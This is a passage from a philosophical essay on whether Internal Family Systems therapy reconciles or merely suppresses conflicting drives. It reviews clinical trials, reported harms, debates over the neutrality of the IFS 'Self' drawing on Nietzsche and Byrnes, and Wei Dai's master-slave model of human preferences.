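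Whether the distrust could pass the consent test depends on what it consists of. If it rests on a false belief, getting to know people from the region may correct it, which is close to what Plato means by persuasion. If it includes a reasonable fear of fraud, she can keep the fear and check everyone's references equally. But she may also enjoy looking down on people, and she would be right to get rid of that pleasure because it has no aim worth preserving.

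Velleman's objection to Frankfurt still matters here, because a manager who tells herself that the prejudice is no part of her may stop hiding the addresses. The applicants' interests also shouldn't have to wait until she has reconciled her drives, so she should keep the distrust from influencing her decisions today and look into its origins later.

For the third case, suppose Huck had reported Jim and learned not to think about him. His sympathy no longer affects what he does, but it comes back when he sees a man in chains. He avoids the river because it reminds him of the raft. While he was on the raft, he would never have agreed to a process that taught him to forget his friend. Huck gets the same results as the recovering addict on every test, although the addict has done well and Huck has done something terrible. The two cases differ in what the drives aim at and in what happens to Jim,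 so a closer look at Huck's inner harmony wouldn't help to tell them apart.

Even Twain's Huck, who protects Jim, in effect suppresses his conscience rather than reconciling his drives. He still believes he did wrong, but he thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to do whatever comes handiest from then on.

### Is every part welcome?

IFS therapists often say that all parts are welcome. This is fairly good advice about listening to drives, even in the hard cases. The addict may learn something from asking what his craving is for, and Huck would have done better to take his sympathy seriously. But the advice is wrong if it means that every drive should survive or keep some say in what a person does.

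Korsgaard recalls in *Kant and the Constitutional Model* that Kant once said every rational being must wish to be free of inclinations altogether. He later took this back and held that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to root them out would be futile, harmful and blameworthy. His later view is a general reason to be careful about eliminating drives. It seems right about hunger, and probably about ambition and the wish for rest. It is much less convincing about a craving for heroin or contempt for people from one region. A person acquires these and can lose them without losing anything she needs.

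Suppression is easiest to justify when a drive threatens serious harm and there is no time to change it, as with the manager who has to draw up a shortlist this week. A person can also discover more easily that she was wrong if she has suppressed a drive than if she has eliminated it. The sight of a man in chains can still trouble Huck and make him think again if he has only suppressed his sympathy, but not if he has eliminated it. So when a person isn't sure which of her drives is better, she may have reason to suppress one rather than eliminate it, even though suppression takes continued effort.

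IFS could keep its rule by classing the craving and the contempt as burdens, which a part can drop and still be welcome. But Huck could have used this distinction to reject his loyalty to Jim. Back on the raft, he blames his upbringing, thinking that a boy who doesn't get started right when he is little has no chance of learning to do right. He sees his loyalty as a weakness left over from a bad childhood, which is close to what IFS means by a burden. A therapist who shared his town's morals could have listened patiently as Huck described his sympathy for Jim, and then helped him let it go.

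## What does the evidence from therapy and psychology show?

Huck might well have left such a therapist feeling better. A trial that measured only his distress would have counted him as a success, even though the treatment had ended his loyalty to Jim. Most research on IFS has measured distress, so what the researchers asked matters as well as what they found.

### Trials of Internal Family Systems

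*A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Internal Family Systems-based Psychotherapeutic Intervention* (Shadick, Sowell and colleagues, 2013) reports the first randomised trial of IFS. The researchers assigned 39 people with arthritis to nine months of IFS and 40 to a comparison group that received information about the disease by post. At the end, the IFS group reported less pain and better physical function, though both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The difference in pain was about half a standard deviation. A year later, the IFS group still reported less joint pain, fewer depressive symptoms and more self-compassion, but there was no lasting improvement in anxiety or disease activity.

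All the lasting gains were self-reported, by patients who knew whether they had received nine months of therapy or leaflets. Rheumatologists who didn't know which group a patient was in scored disease activity and found no lasting improvement. Regular attention from a therapist might ease pain and low mood whatever the therapist believes about parts. Schwartz also co-wrote the study.

He also co-wrote *Internal Family Systems (IFS) Treatment for PTSD and Comorbid Conditions*, a 2021 journal article by Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues that reported a pilot study of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). According to IFS Institute's *Internal Family Systems (IFS) Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)*, 17 adults who had been through several kinds of childhood trauma received 16 sessions of 90 minutes each, and the institute's sister foundation paid for the research. Of the 13 people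 with the diagnosis who finished the sessions, only one still had it a month later.

That is a striking result, but the study had no comparison group, and people often enter treatment when they are at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. Hodgdon and colleagues give an effect size of −4.46, which would mean symptoms fell by almost four and a half standard deviations. The way the study chose its patients may have inflated this figure. According to its registration, as listed on Syfrah, the trial admitted only people who scored between 55 and 80 on a symptom scale. If their scores were spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation at the start would be only about 7 points, and a fall of 30 points would give an effect size above 4.

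Since then, researchers at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts have tested an online group version called PARTS, which usually combines 16 weekly group meetings with eight individual sessions. In *Online group-based internal family systems treatment for posttraumatic stress disorder* (2024), the symptoms of 15 patients fell by 0.7 standard deviations after 16 weeks and by 0.9 after 24. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) tested a 12-week version with ten adults who had both PTSD and a substance use disorder, and found that symptoms and cravings both fell. *Efficacy of an Online, Group-Based Internal Family Systems (IFS) Intervention* (Tobiasz Veltz, 2025) pooled four studies with 76 participants and found large improvements in every group of PTSD symptoms. All these results measure change from the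 patients' own condition before treatment.

Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, assigning 60 patients to PARTS or to a nature-based stress-reduction program. Both groups had the same number of group and individual sessions, and the trial's registration on Syfrah lists the nature program as an "attention placebo". PTSD symptoms fell clearly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The PARTS patients attended more of their group sessions and liked them better. With 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so PARTS may still be moderately better or worse than the nature program.

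Other comparisons with active treatments had similar results. Matuschak's *Internal family systems* cites a study of 37 women in which depression fell about equally with IFS and with cognitive behavioral therapy. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review of many kinds of group treatment, found large benefits over waiting lists but no significant benefit over active alternatives. IFS probably helps many people, perhaps about as much as other treatments that give them the same amount of time and attention, but the trials don't show that working with parts is what helps.

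The therapy's reputation is much stronger than this evidence. *Internal Family Systems Model*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that a national registry listed IFS as an evidence-based practice in 2015, when the arthritis trial was the only one of these studies in print. *Internal Family Systems* (Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene, 2024) counted 45,764 therapists on the website Psychology Today who mentioned using it by April 2024. Scott Alexander jokes in *Book Review: The Others Within Us* that there always has to be a hot new therapy that does brilliantly in its first few small studies.

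### What the questionnaires asked

Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, studied what changes in people who do the PARTS program. They enrolled 30 patients, of whom 24 finished, and gave them questionnaires before the program and two weeks after it. Self-compassion and decentering, which is the ability to observe a thought or feeling without getting caught up in it, together rose by about 1.2 standard deviations. Self-critical brooding and trouble managing emotions fell by about 1.0, and PTSD symptoms by about 0.6. Patients who gained more compassion and decentering tended to lose more symptoms.

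The study had no comparison group and couldn't show whether compassion rose before the symptoms fell. Ally and her colleagues also point out that psychologists developed these questionnaires for mindfulness training, not for what IFS calls unblending.

If the doctor filled in the same questionnaires after six months of therapy, she would report that she criticises herself less and can notice the pull of the lab without following it. Both could be true whether she had reconciled her drives or had learned to notice her ambition every Sunday without acting on it, until it stopped bothering her. None of the scales measures what a drive was aimed at or whether the person still acts on it.

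One patient's account was more relevant to the question. The patient used to think "I hate this part about me" but now felt that "there's a reason for all of these parts". Recognising that a drive has a reason is a good start, but a person can do that and still never act on the reason.

The fall in cravings in the substance-use pilot is hard to interpret. As with the recovering addict, the cravings may have weakened because patients dealt with the pain behind them, or only because they stayed off the drug.

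### Harms

Ally and colleagues recorded no adverse events in their 2026 study. Most of the worrying reports come from outside the trials, which have treated carefully chosen patients. The PTSD pilot, for example, excluded people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or dissociative identity disorder. Brownstone and colleagues think that therapists now use IFS too freely with people who have trouble telling what is real, and that encouraging such people to split themselves into parts could make them more disorganised. Their concern comes from clinical observation, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

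They also mention lawsuits in which former clients said IFS therapists had introduced false memories. The best-known allegations concern Castlewood, a residential center in Missouri. Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* retells the story of Elizabeth, a teenager who went there in 2011 with an eating disorder. Four months later, she said her father and his friends had been sexually assaulting her since she was four. At a court hearing, she appeared to act out different characters, which she called managers, firefighters and protectors.

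IFS Institute's *Response to New York Magazine Article* says that what allegedly happened at Castlewood was contrary to IFS. Richard Schwartz trained staff and consulted there, but he wasn't the Mark Schwartz who ran the center, and the lawsuits didn't name him. The institute adds that IFS doesn't accept recovered memories as fact without other supporting evidence. This is a fair defense of Richard Schwartz, but it's less reassuring about the method, because a therapist can follow the steps sincerely and still suggest things to a client. The problem isn't unique to IFS. Psychiatric Times' *Patients Versus Therapists* cites a 1998 estimate of about 200 cases in which patients had sued over false memories from therapy.

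### Are parts found or created?

Elizabeth must have learned in treatment to call one of her parts a firefighter, so a sceptic will wonder how much of the rest of her account also came from there.

IFS therapists believe that the parts they find were there all along. Skeptics reply that a question such as "What is this part afraid of?" already assumes a part and a fear, and a cooperative client with a good imagination can supply both. Even disagreement can be drawn into the therapy. In *Trauma's New Look*, the journalist Jess McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz that she doubted his approach. He asked her to home in on her skepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. If every doubt about parts can itself be treated as a part, no client's doubts can count against the theory.

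A common reply is that the answers surprise people. Some who try the exercise say they can't choose what a part will tell them, and that making it say something else would feel like lying. But novelists often say their characters surprise them too. Surprise is some evidence that a person didn't deliberately invent the answer, but not much evidence that the answer is true.

Therapists probably find the motive but help to create the character. Long before the doctor saw a therapist, her colleagues could have confirmed that she worked every weekend, but not that the pressure to work was protecting a girl of eleven. She may remember the silent supper accurately, but it may have nothing to do with why she works. In that case, therapy could try to soothe a fear she never had and leave her actual reason for working unaddressed.

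DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026) points to a Vox article in which Sigal Samuel and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discuss how IFS might help clients and also harm them "epistemically", meaning in what they believe about themselves. The doctor can partly protect herself by treating what a part tells her as a guess and testing it. If her drive towards research comes from a fear of being ordinary, it should weaken after a public success and strengthen after a rejection. If it changes with her patients' needs instead, the story about the exam is probably wrong.

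### Research on inner conflict itself

Studies of how people resolve conflicts between their motives are more relevant here than studies that only measure symptoms. In two-chair dialogue, which Leslie Greenberg adapted from gestalt therapy, a client speaks as her inner critic from one chair, then moves to another to answer. In 1982, Greenberg and Webster reported on 31 people who used the method for six weeks to work on a decision they couldn't make. They counted a conflict as resolved if the client first attacked herself as the critic, then said from the other chair what she felt and wanted, and then softened when speaking as the critic. People who went through this sequence were less undecided and less anxious afterwards than people who didn't. In a later experiment, Clarke and Greenberg found that the dialogue reduced indecision more than training in problem-solving did.

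These studies support the idea that a harsh drive can change once the other side has answered it, but they don't show whether the critic's concern was addressed or abandoned. The doctor would be less undecided whether her critic softened because she had promised to finish the project by the summer or because it had given up on her.

William Stiles gives a more detailed account of how such a change might happen. He describes a person as a community of voices, each left by past experience, and traces how the community takes in an unwelcome voice over eight stages, numbered 0 to 7. At stage 0, the person keeps the voice entirely out of awareness. She then notices and avoids it (1), becomes vaguely aware of a problem (2), states the problem clearly (3), comes to understand it (4), tries out that understanding (5), solves the problem in some situations (6), and finally can use the voice as a resource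 (7). Trained raters assign these stages by reading transcripts of sessions. Understanding requires what Stiles calls a meaning bridge, a way of describing the problem that both sides can accept. For the doctor, this might be "I want to be useful to people, and my father is one of them."

The evidence comes mostly from close studies of a few clients. Detert and colleagues compared four people who did well in a very short therapy for mild depression with four who did badly. All four who did well reached the stage of understanding, and none of the others did. Eight people are too few to establish much, but the raters did at least assess whether the unwelcome voice had been heard.

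Stiles's stages also show why relief is a poor guide. Someone at stage 0 may feel little distress because she is successfully avoiding the voice. Her distress rises as the voice begins to come through, and falls as she comes to terms with it. A doctor who has never let herself think about her father's loneliness and one who has fully dealt with it could both score low on a depression scale. If therapy moved the first doctor from stage 0 to stage 2, she would feel worse, and a trial that measured only symptoms would record a failure.

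Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory instead contrasts introjected motives with integrated ones. A motive is introjected when people act on it under inner pressure, to avoid guilt or to feel worthy, and integrated when it fits with their other values and they act on it willingly. The theory uses "integrated" as a term of praise. Ryan and Connell asked schoolchildren why they did their schoolwork. Both the children who gave introjected reasons and those who thought the work was important tried hard. But introjected reasons went with anxiety and coping badly after failure, while thinking the work was important went with enjoyment and coping well. So we couldn't tell from the doctor's Sunday visits to her father which kind of motive she had.

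Deci and colleagues used an experiment to tell such motives apart. They gave people the very dull task of pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. They varied whether they explained the task's purpose, acknowledged that it might be boring, and avoided pressuring language. Then they left each person free to continue or stop. Among people who had received at least two of these three kinds of support, those who continued longer tended to say that they felt free and found the task worthwhile. With less support, those who continued longer tended to say the opposite. So some people who persisted seemed to have accepted the task, while others seemed to be giving in to pressure.

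This is probably the best experimental evidence that hearing an objection changes how people settle a conflict, and not only how they feel about it. But the conflict in the experiment is very different from the doctor's. Boredom with dots of light is a minor objection, and the experimenters were asking people to accept a demand from outside, while both of the doctor's demands are her own.

### Fusion and cooperation in dissociative identity disorder

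People with dissociative identity disorder (DID) have two or more distinct identities and usually have gaps in their memory. Clinicians disagree about the goal of treatment. Some aim for fusion, in which the identities merge. Others accept cooperation, in which the identities remain separate but share information and make decisions together.

The 2011 guidelines of the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation call full fusion the most stable outcome. They accept cooperation between identities for patients who can't fuse or don't want to, but warn that these patients may be more likely to relapse under severe stress. The guidelines also tell therapists not to ask patients to ignore an identity or get rid of it. Some patients nevertheless fear fusion as a kind of death. Defenders of fusion answer that nothing dies, because the memories, skills and feelings of each identity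 pass to the whole person.

Fusion may therefore reconcile identities or eliminate them, depending on what survives. Suppose one identity has spent years keeping a younger one safe, and the two then fuse. If the patient looks after herself well afterwards, the protector's concern has survived, though the protector is no longer a separate identity. If she stops caring about her safety, the concern has gone too. Cooperation can fail less obviously, when one identity makes all the decisions and the others have learned not to object.

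Very little research compares the two goals. Ellason and Ross re-examined 54 former inpatients after two years and found that the 12 whose identities had fused had improved more than the rest. But nobody had assigned patients to fuse, and those who did may have been healthier or better supported to begin with. The researchers measured symptoms but not what each identity had wanted.

*Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* describes the first randomised trial in the field, which tested neither goal. The trial gave 59 patients individual therapy, either alone or with 20 sessions in a group that taught them to cope with dissociation. Patients who also attended the group improved more in daily functioning, but dissociative symptoms didn't improve in either condition. Brownstone and colleagues point out that the usual aim with such patients is to integrate dissociated parts,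 and fear that careless use of IFS could make those parts more separate. This is a reason for caution with these patients, but we can infer little from it about the doctor, who has always known that the drives are hers.

### A study that could tell reconciliation from suppression

Researchers could recruit 300 people who, like the doctor, have been torn for at least a year between work and caring for a parent. They would assign 100 to IFS, 100 to training in self-control and 100 to supportive conversation, with equal time for each. The self-control training would teach people to put unwanted thoughts aside and avoid temptation, so that group's results would show what suppression looks like on every measure. With groups of this size, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

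The most important work would come before treatment. An interviewer who never mentions parts would ask each person what each side of the conflict was for, and would ask a close friend the same question. The doctor might say that the project could help patients and that she can't bear to think of her father eating alone. Because these answers would be on record, a therapist couldn't later suggest a concern that happened to fit the outcome. The interviewer would also film her on an evening when she was absorbed in her work, and ask which ways of changing her mind she would accept.

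Six and twelve months after treatment, assessors who didn't know who had received what would check several things.

- They would offer her choices that therapy never covered. If a Sunday in the lab would help ten patients, or ten thousand, would she go? A drive with real influence should make her answer depend on the number.
- They would send questions to her phone on tired evenings, and in a week when her father was away, to see whether the old pressure returned.
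- They would ask what she now avoids, such as journals or old colleagues.
- They would show her the film and ask whether the treatment had kept to the terms she set.

Friends' reports and her diary would help check her answers, since a grateful patient may want her therapist to look good. The first three checks should give a different pattern for each way a conflict can end.

| How the conflict ended | Do her choices respond to the drive's concern? | Does the drive return under stress? | Does she use restraint or avoidance? | Distress |
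|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Yes | Little | Little | Low |
| Compromise | Yes, within the agreed shares | It keeps pressing for more | Some | Varies |
| Suppression | No | Yes | Often a lot | Can be low |
| Elimination | No | No | Little | Low |

Existing trials of IFS have mostly measured the last column, where three of the four endings can look alike. If IFS works as Schwartz believes, IFS patients should differ from the self-control group in the first three columns even when both groups feel equally well. If the groups looked the same in those columns too, the calm that IFS patients report would not be evidence that their drives had been reconciled.

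## Is the Self a neutral judge or one more drive?

Even if the IFS patients in such a study did best on every measure, something in each patient would still have decided, during therapy, when a drive had been fully heard and what it could do from then on. In IFS, the Self decides this, so it makes the final decision about the doctor's ten hours. If the Self favors some drives over others, her calm afterwards may mean only that the drives it favors got what they wanted.

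The objection runs as follows.

1. Integration needs something that decides when a part has had its say and what its new role may be.
2. Whatever decides has preferences of its own.
3. So the outcome reflects those preferences.

Strictly, (3) follows from (1) and (2) only if the preferences are relevant to the case. A judge who loves sailing can still settle a quarrel over a garden fence fairly, because sailing has nothing to do with fences.

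IFS probably favors one way of looking at a drive from the start. When the doctor said that she hated her drive towards research, the therapist treated the hatred as a part and had her ask it to step back. When she said that she was curious about the drive, the therapist took this as a sign of the Self and didn't have her ask the curiosity to step back. So IFS counts some attitudes towards a drive as bias but not others, which may be a sensible way to sort them.

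### Nietzsche on who is complaining

In section 109 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche lists six ways to fight a violent drive. A person can avoid occasions for it, restrict it to fixed times, indulge it until it disgusts him, connect it with a painful thought, throw himself into something else, or weaken his whole body, as ascetics do. Nietzsche says that the wish to fight the drive comes from a rival drive, such as a wish for rest, a fear of disgrace, or love, and that the intellect is only the rival's "blind instrument". He thinks that when people believe they are complaining about a drive, one drive is really complaining about another. On this view, Frankfurt's man who disowns his jealousy is only reporting which drive he has sided with.

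The doctor's therapy fits this quite well. She went to the therapist because she couldn't stop working, a complaint that could easily have come from her guilt. If she had gone because of her drive towards research, she would have asked for help with the hours she loses to worrying about her father. The therapist would then have started by asking what the guilt was afraid of. Either course of therapy could be kind and patient, but each would start by treating a different drive as the problem.

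An IFS therapist could answer that Nietzsche describes ways to fight a drive, whereas the Self listens to it. But listening could also serve a rival drive, since Nietzsche counts the wish for rest among such rivals. Someone tired of inner conflict may want peace more than a fair result, and patient listening is a good way to get peace.

Nietzsche asserts that a rival drive is always present but doesn't prove it. The doctor might simply notice that she had invented the March deadline. Nietzsche could reply that noticing this would change nothing unless she also wanted something the deadline was preventing. That seems right, and it suggests that deciding always requires a motive. But the motive might be a wish to understand herself or to be fair to every side, and neither obviously rivals the drive towards research. So Nietzsche makes (2) plausible without showing how badly the judge's preferences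 distort the result.

### Byrnes on imagined approval

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a drive that might be doing the judging. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and writes about how the brain produces motivation, proposes that people have an innate reward for approval. The doctor feels good when a friend or someone she admires is pleased with her, and bad when they disapprove. Just imagining their reaction gives her a fainter version of the same reward. Because imagining a reaction is so easy, Byrnes suspects that people may do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it. It took him a long time to realise that he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

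Approval then affects how people think about themselves. The thought "here I am at my desk, solving for x" is about oneself in a way that "now solve for x" is not. Byrnes argues that people closely associate picturing themselves with picturing how they look to others, so thoughts about themselves feel good or bad largely depending on what their friends and idols admire. He also argues that ego-syntonic desires, the ones a person is glad to have, are roughly those that feel good when she pictures herself having or acting on them.

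His example is someone who likes reading in bed and also likes walking alone outdoors. If this person's friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will see walking as what he really wants and complain that he is addicted to his book. If they admire people who are well read, he will see reading as what he really wants and blame his walks on restlessness. He enjoys both activities in either case, but he disowns the one his friends don't admire.

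Planning also helps the endorsed desire more than the competing one. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (last revised July 2026), Byrnes describes someone who wants to get up but stays in bed because the pillow is soft. The thought of herself getting up feels good, and in his account an idea that feels good sets off a search for ways to make it happen, which can include directing her own attention. The softness of the pillow also feels good and can keep her in bed, but it involves no thought about herself, so it is unlikely to lead to a plan for weakening her wish to get up.

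Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that reflection allows desires to "scheme against the urges". In a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, he adds that ego-syntonic desires are "well-positioned to squash" ego-dystonic ones. They don't always succeed, and people who want to get up early often stay in bed. Their advantage is greater over months because, Byrnes thinks, they also determine how a person would choose to change herself through drugs or therapy.

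If he is right, the people around the doctor could affect the result of her therapy. She would probably endorse her ambition and see her guilt as an intrusion if she were among researchers who admire discovery. If her therapist admires calm and self-compassion, she might instead see her wish for rest as her own and her ambition as a part that needs help. Byrnes says people care especially about approval from those they find important, and that he feels this himself when he meets famous people he admires. A trusted therapist could easily have the same effect without intending to.

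If Byrnes is right in *The Active Self*, the doctor may feel a difference between making a decision herself and a part taking over, but that feeling is little evidence that no drive made the decision. He argues that the inner decider people seem to feel corresponds to nothing in the brain. The desires people endorse seem to belong to this decider and urges seem to intrude on it, although the same brain produces both. Byrnes isn't discussing the Self of IFS, which is a state.

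His account also fits Huck Finn, who disowns his sympathy for Jim in a town that admires people who return runaway slaves. Later in the novel, he imagines how ashamed he would be to meet anyone from home again. He still protects Jim, so a disowned drive can win even when a great deal is at stake.

It is hard to say how far to believe the account. Byrnes admits that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found some of the brain cells it relies on. He also says approval is the main source of endorsed desires but not the only one. He thinks someone saving for a car is usually enjoying real or imagined approval, but she may simply like getting closer to having the car. He also thinks people who see themselves as rebels are almost certainly following norms they took from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters. If imagined approval can explain both conformity and rebellion, it is hard to know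 what evidence would count against the account.

One possible test is to look at people who get little reward from approval. They should have a weaker sense of which desires are really theirs. In a note from May 2026, Byrnes says that at least some sociopaths apparently lack a strong sense of self, but he offers this as an illustration, not a test.

A reader's comment on *6 reasons* describes something closer to an experiment. The reader, who had been "pathologically selfless", deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional type of person. Afterwards, they felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit, which they had almost never felt before, and were basically unaffected by the deaths of loved ones. This is only one person's report, but if it is accurate, replacing the imagined person changed what the reader endorsed and also did some damage.

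### Revenge, greatness and self-denial

Sotala quotes the eight qualities that IFS ascribes to the Self: calmness, curiosity, clarity, compassion, confidence, creativity, courage and connectedness. Curiosity and clarity would help a person consider almost any drive. Calm and compassion are less neutral, because they conflict with the aims of some drives.

Suppose a colleague published the doctor's results as his own, and she wants revenge. When she looks for the fear behind this drive, she finds that she is afraid people will keep taking advantage of her. She writes to the journal, which addresses that fear, and the colleague may lose credit for the results. But she also wanted him to suffer because he deserves it. That aim isn't a fear, and a compassionate judge would reject it no matter how long the judge listened.

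Byrnes's work gives another reason to doubt that compassion is neutral here. In *Social drives 1*, he suggests that a single brain circuit underlies both compassion and spite, and that a person feels one or the other depending on whether she sees someone as a friend or an enemy. If so, compassion for the colleague comes from a drive just as much as the wish to hurt him does. Compassion is still the better of the two, and the doctor has good reason to let it decide, because cruelty is bad. But that is a moral judgment, which the Self's neutrality can't supply.

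The Self's confidence, courage and creativity would help a drive for greatness, but its calm poses a problem. Suppose the doctor wants to make a discovery that people will remember in a century, and she believes that this will take ten years of restlessness and neglected friendships. Therapy has dealt with her fear of being ordinary, but some of the ambition remains. She now has to decide, while calm, whether the discovery is worth ten such years, and she will naturally see those years as a great sacrifice. When she was restless, she thought calm was a waste of time, and it isn't obvious that she was wrong.

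An ascetic drive conflicts less with calm, which many monks have valued highly. Suppose the doctor feels called to fast, sleep on the floor and give away most of her salary. The Self could probably accept the giving and the simple life, but would find her harshness towards herself harder to accept. An IFS therapist would probably look for a frightened manager behind that harshness. The suspicion is reasonable, because Margie's anorexia was also a form of severe self-denial. But a sincere ascetic may think that self-compassion is just an excuse for comfort. If he could choose the judge, he would choose a stern one, who would probably decide that the wish for rest was the part that needed a new role.

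Of the three drives, the Self probably treats greatness most fairly and revenge least fairly. A compassionate judge is good at addressing a drive's fears, but may have little to offer a drive that isn't afraid and wants something the judge dislikes.

### Is the Self only a condition for listening?

Defenders of IFS can reply that the Self takes no position and is instead a condition for listening. Sotala holds a version of this view, in which the Self is the state where no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. He describes protectors as emergency overrides that stop a person from being open and curious when that seems dangerous. When these overrides are off, the eight qualities appear to be the mind's default state. He doesn't think people should always stay in that state, because it is sometimes right to blend with an angry part for a while. The mind as a whole can return to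 the Self when the anger is no longer useful.

This is a good account of how people listen to their drives, and the doctor did learn more about her drive towards research when she was curious about it than when she hated it. It is a weaker account of how people decide, because calm helps them notice their drives but doesn't choose between them. Sotala's robot also has a default planner, which picks whatever it predicts will bring the greatest reward. Turning off the overrides would leave the planner running, so even a calm robot's choices would depend on what it found rewarding.

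Calling a drive's share of the votes "disproportionate" also requires a standard for what share it should have. If the doctor's wish for rest has 10 percent of the votes, that may be too little or the right amount, and she can't tell which just by being calm.

Calm may also suit some situations better than others. Sotala cites the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested in 1998 that positive emotions encourage people to play, explore and enjoy company, which builds skills and friendships for later. That makes sense for someone who is safe, but calm could be a poor state in which to consider a drive that is reacting to what may be a real emergency.

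The doctor also can't be sure that every part has stepped back, because she can ask only the parts she notices. Sotala points out that a manager in a mind like his robot's may work by making anything else seem more interesting, which makes it very hard to detect. In a comment on *Social drives 2* that he calls highly speculative, Byrnes suggests that people with a history of very painful emotions may stop looking at their emotions and eventually lose the ability to do so. Someone like that might find no parts to unblend from and conclude much too soon that she was in Self.

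### Parts that pose as the Self

IFS therapists already warn of "Self-like parts", which are managers that sound calm and reasonable and take charge of the session. Therapists can usually recognize a Self-like part by its agenda. It may be in a hurry to fix the other parts, or be kind to them only so that they will change. The therapist can also ask the other parts whether they trust whoever is speaking.

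These checks probably catch many impostors. If the doctor's guilt were posing as the Self, she would become impatient as soon as her drive towards research refused to give up any hours. The checks work less well against a drive that makes her sincerely calm and kind. If Byrnes is right, the wish for approval could do this in a therapist's office, where being calm and kind earns approval.

It might help the doctor to imagine different audiences. After deciding how to divide her ten hours, she could picture explaining the decision to the researchers she most admires, and then to her father's oldest friends. If she wants six hours in the lab when she pictures the researchers and one when she pictures the friends, her judgment depends heavily on whose approval she has in mind. Imagining that nobody will ever know is a less reliable check. Byrnes thinks that the prospect of disapproval can still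 feel bad even when she imagines this, just as a giant spider can still frighten someone who knows that it can't get out of its box.

If the doctor's decision stays the same, she has some evidence that one group's approval isn't determining it. But she hasn't ruled out the influence of a preference that everyone she can imagine shares. Huck could have pictured one neighbor after another, and nearly all of them would have told him to report Jim.

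### Is a biased judge good enough?

A defender could also accept the whole objection and say that it doesn't matter very much, because something has to decide, every candidate has preferences, and the Self's are better than those of guilt or hatred. We accept human judges for similar reasons, even though they have preferences too.

As practical advice, this is largely right. A curious judge who dislikes what a drive wants will at least find out what it wants, and the doctor can use that information if she changes her mind later. Courts also limit bias without needing judges who have no opinions. Judges give reasons and withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and the losing side can appeal. The doctor could write down why she decided against the project and reread her reasons on an evening when she feels restless and ambitious. If they still seem good, she can be more confident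 that she didn't decide that way only because she was calm.

The reply gives less support to the idea that integration is a good model for reflecting on values. People reflect partly to find out how much weight calm, compassion or the approval of friends should have, and they can't settle this fairly if one of the three is already in charge. A defender who calls the Self the best available judge also needs a standard of good judgment that doesn't come from the Self. Judging by what other people admire may work well in a humane town, but in Huck's town it would have meant sending Jim back to slavery.

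## Whose preferences count in a divided mind?

Even a perfectly fair judge needs to know whose claims to consider. The therapist considered the drives that the doctor noticed in their sessions, such as guilt and ambition. If something in the doctor that she never notices also has preferences, those may count too, and on one view only those preferences count.

### The master and the slave

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a toy mind divided into an unconscious master and a conscious slave. The master always wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, because the slave controls everything the agent does and says, but it can secretly rewrite the slave's goals, reward the slave with pleasure and punish it with pain. The slave wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever the master has most recently made it want.

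The model reproduces some puzzling facts about people. Most people like pleasure but would refuse to spend their lives wired to a machine that supplied it. Such a life would bring the master no status or power, so the master gives the slave an aversion to the machine. People who seek power for altruistic reasons often drop the altruism once they have the power. In the model they were sincere, because the slave was altruistic until the master no longer needed it to be. The model does less well with mathematicians. One commenter objected that mathematics brings too little status to explain why so many talented people have devoted themselves to it.

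Suppose the slave currently loves number theory, and a powerful helper offers to give this agent what it really wants. Wei Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences the helper should serve.

### The whole agent or the slave alone

If the helper looks at the agent as a whole, the master's preferences seem to be the real ones. Any complex mind has subroutines with their own goals, and nobody counts those goals among the mind's true preferences. On this view, the slave's love of number theory is a means to status, and the helper could supply the status without the mathematics. But the slave would sincerely protest, and it controls everything the agent says. Wei Dai adds, in the slave's favor, that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally and that the slave runs the agent from day to day.

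Scott Alexander had already sided with the conscious mind in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He discusses a drunk who has lost his wife and children. On what he calls the Naive Theory, the man really wants to stop drinking, but an unconscious force takes control of his actions. On the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind makes him think otherwise. Alexander argues that in both theories the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does, and that they differ only in which preference they call real. He prefers the Naive Theory because conscious minds have experiences, can be rational and can take morality into account.

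Excluding any drive that a person hasn't noticed yet would be a poor rule for therapy. The Rat Man's hatred of his father was unconscious, and he needed to acknowledge it to recover.

Wei Dai's own objection is that the slave's preferences change. A helper who came in March would provide a life of number theory, but by June the slave might want a career in politics. A commenter replied that people often come to love someone by chance and love them no less for it. That is a good answer to concerns about where a desire came from, but the March helper also needs to know how long it will last.

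Making the slave's current preferences permanent also has odd results. Another commenter imagined a helper who did this for a young boy. The boy would want sweets and video games forever and never stop finding girls disgusting, so some rewriting by the master seems to be part of growing up. A third commenter was glad to have changed, but said the changes were a disaster, "tantamount to death", for the boy he had been 15 years earlier. If a boy's refusal doesn't count against growing up, we need a reason why the mathematician's refusal should count against taking up politics.

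### Hanson's compromise

The third answer is a compromise between master and slave. Wei Dai thought this came closest to the view of the economist Robin Hanson, whose writing had largely inspired the model, but he couldn't see the reason for a compromise and asked someone to explain.

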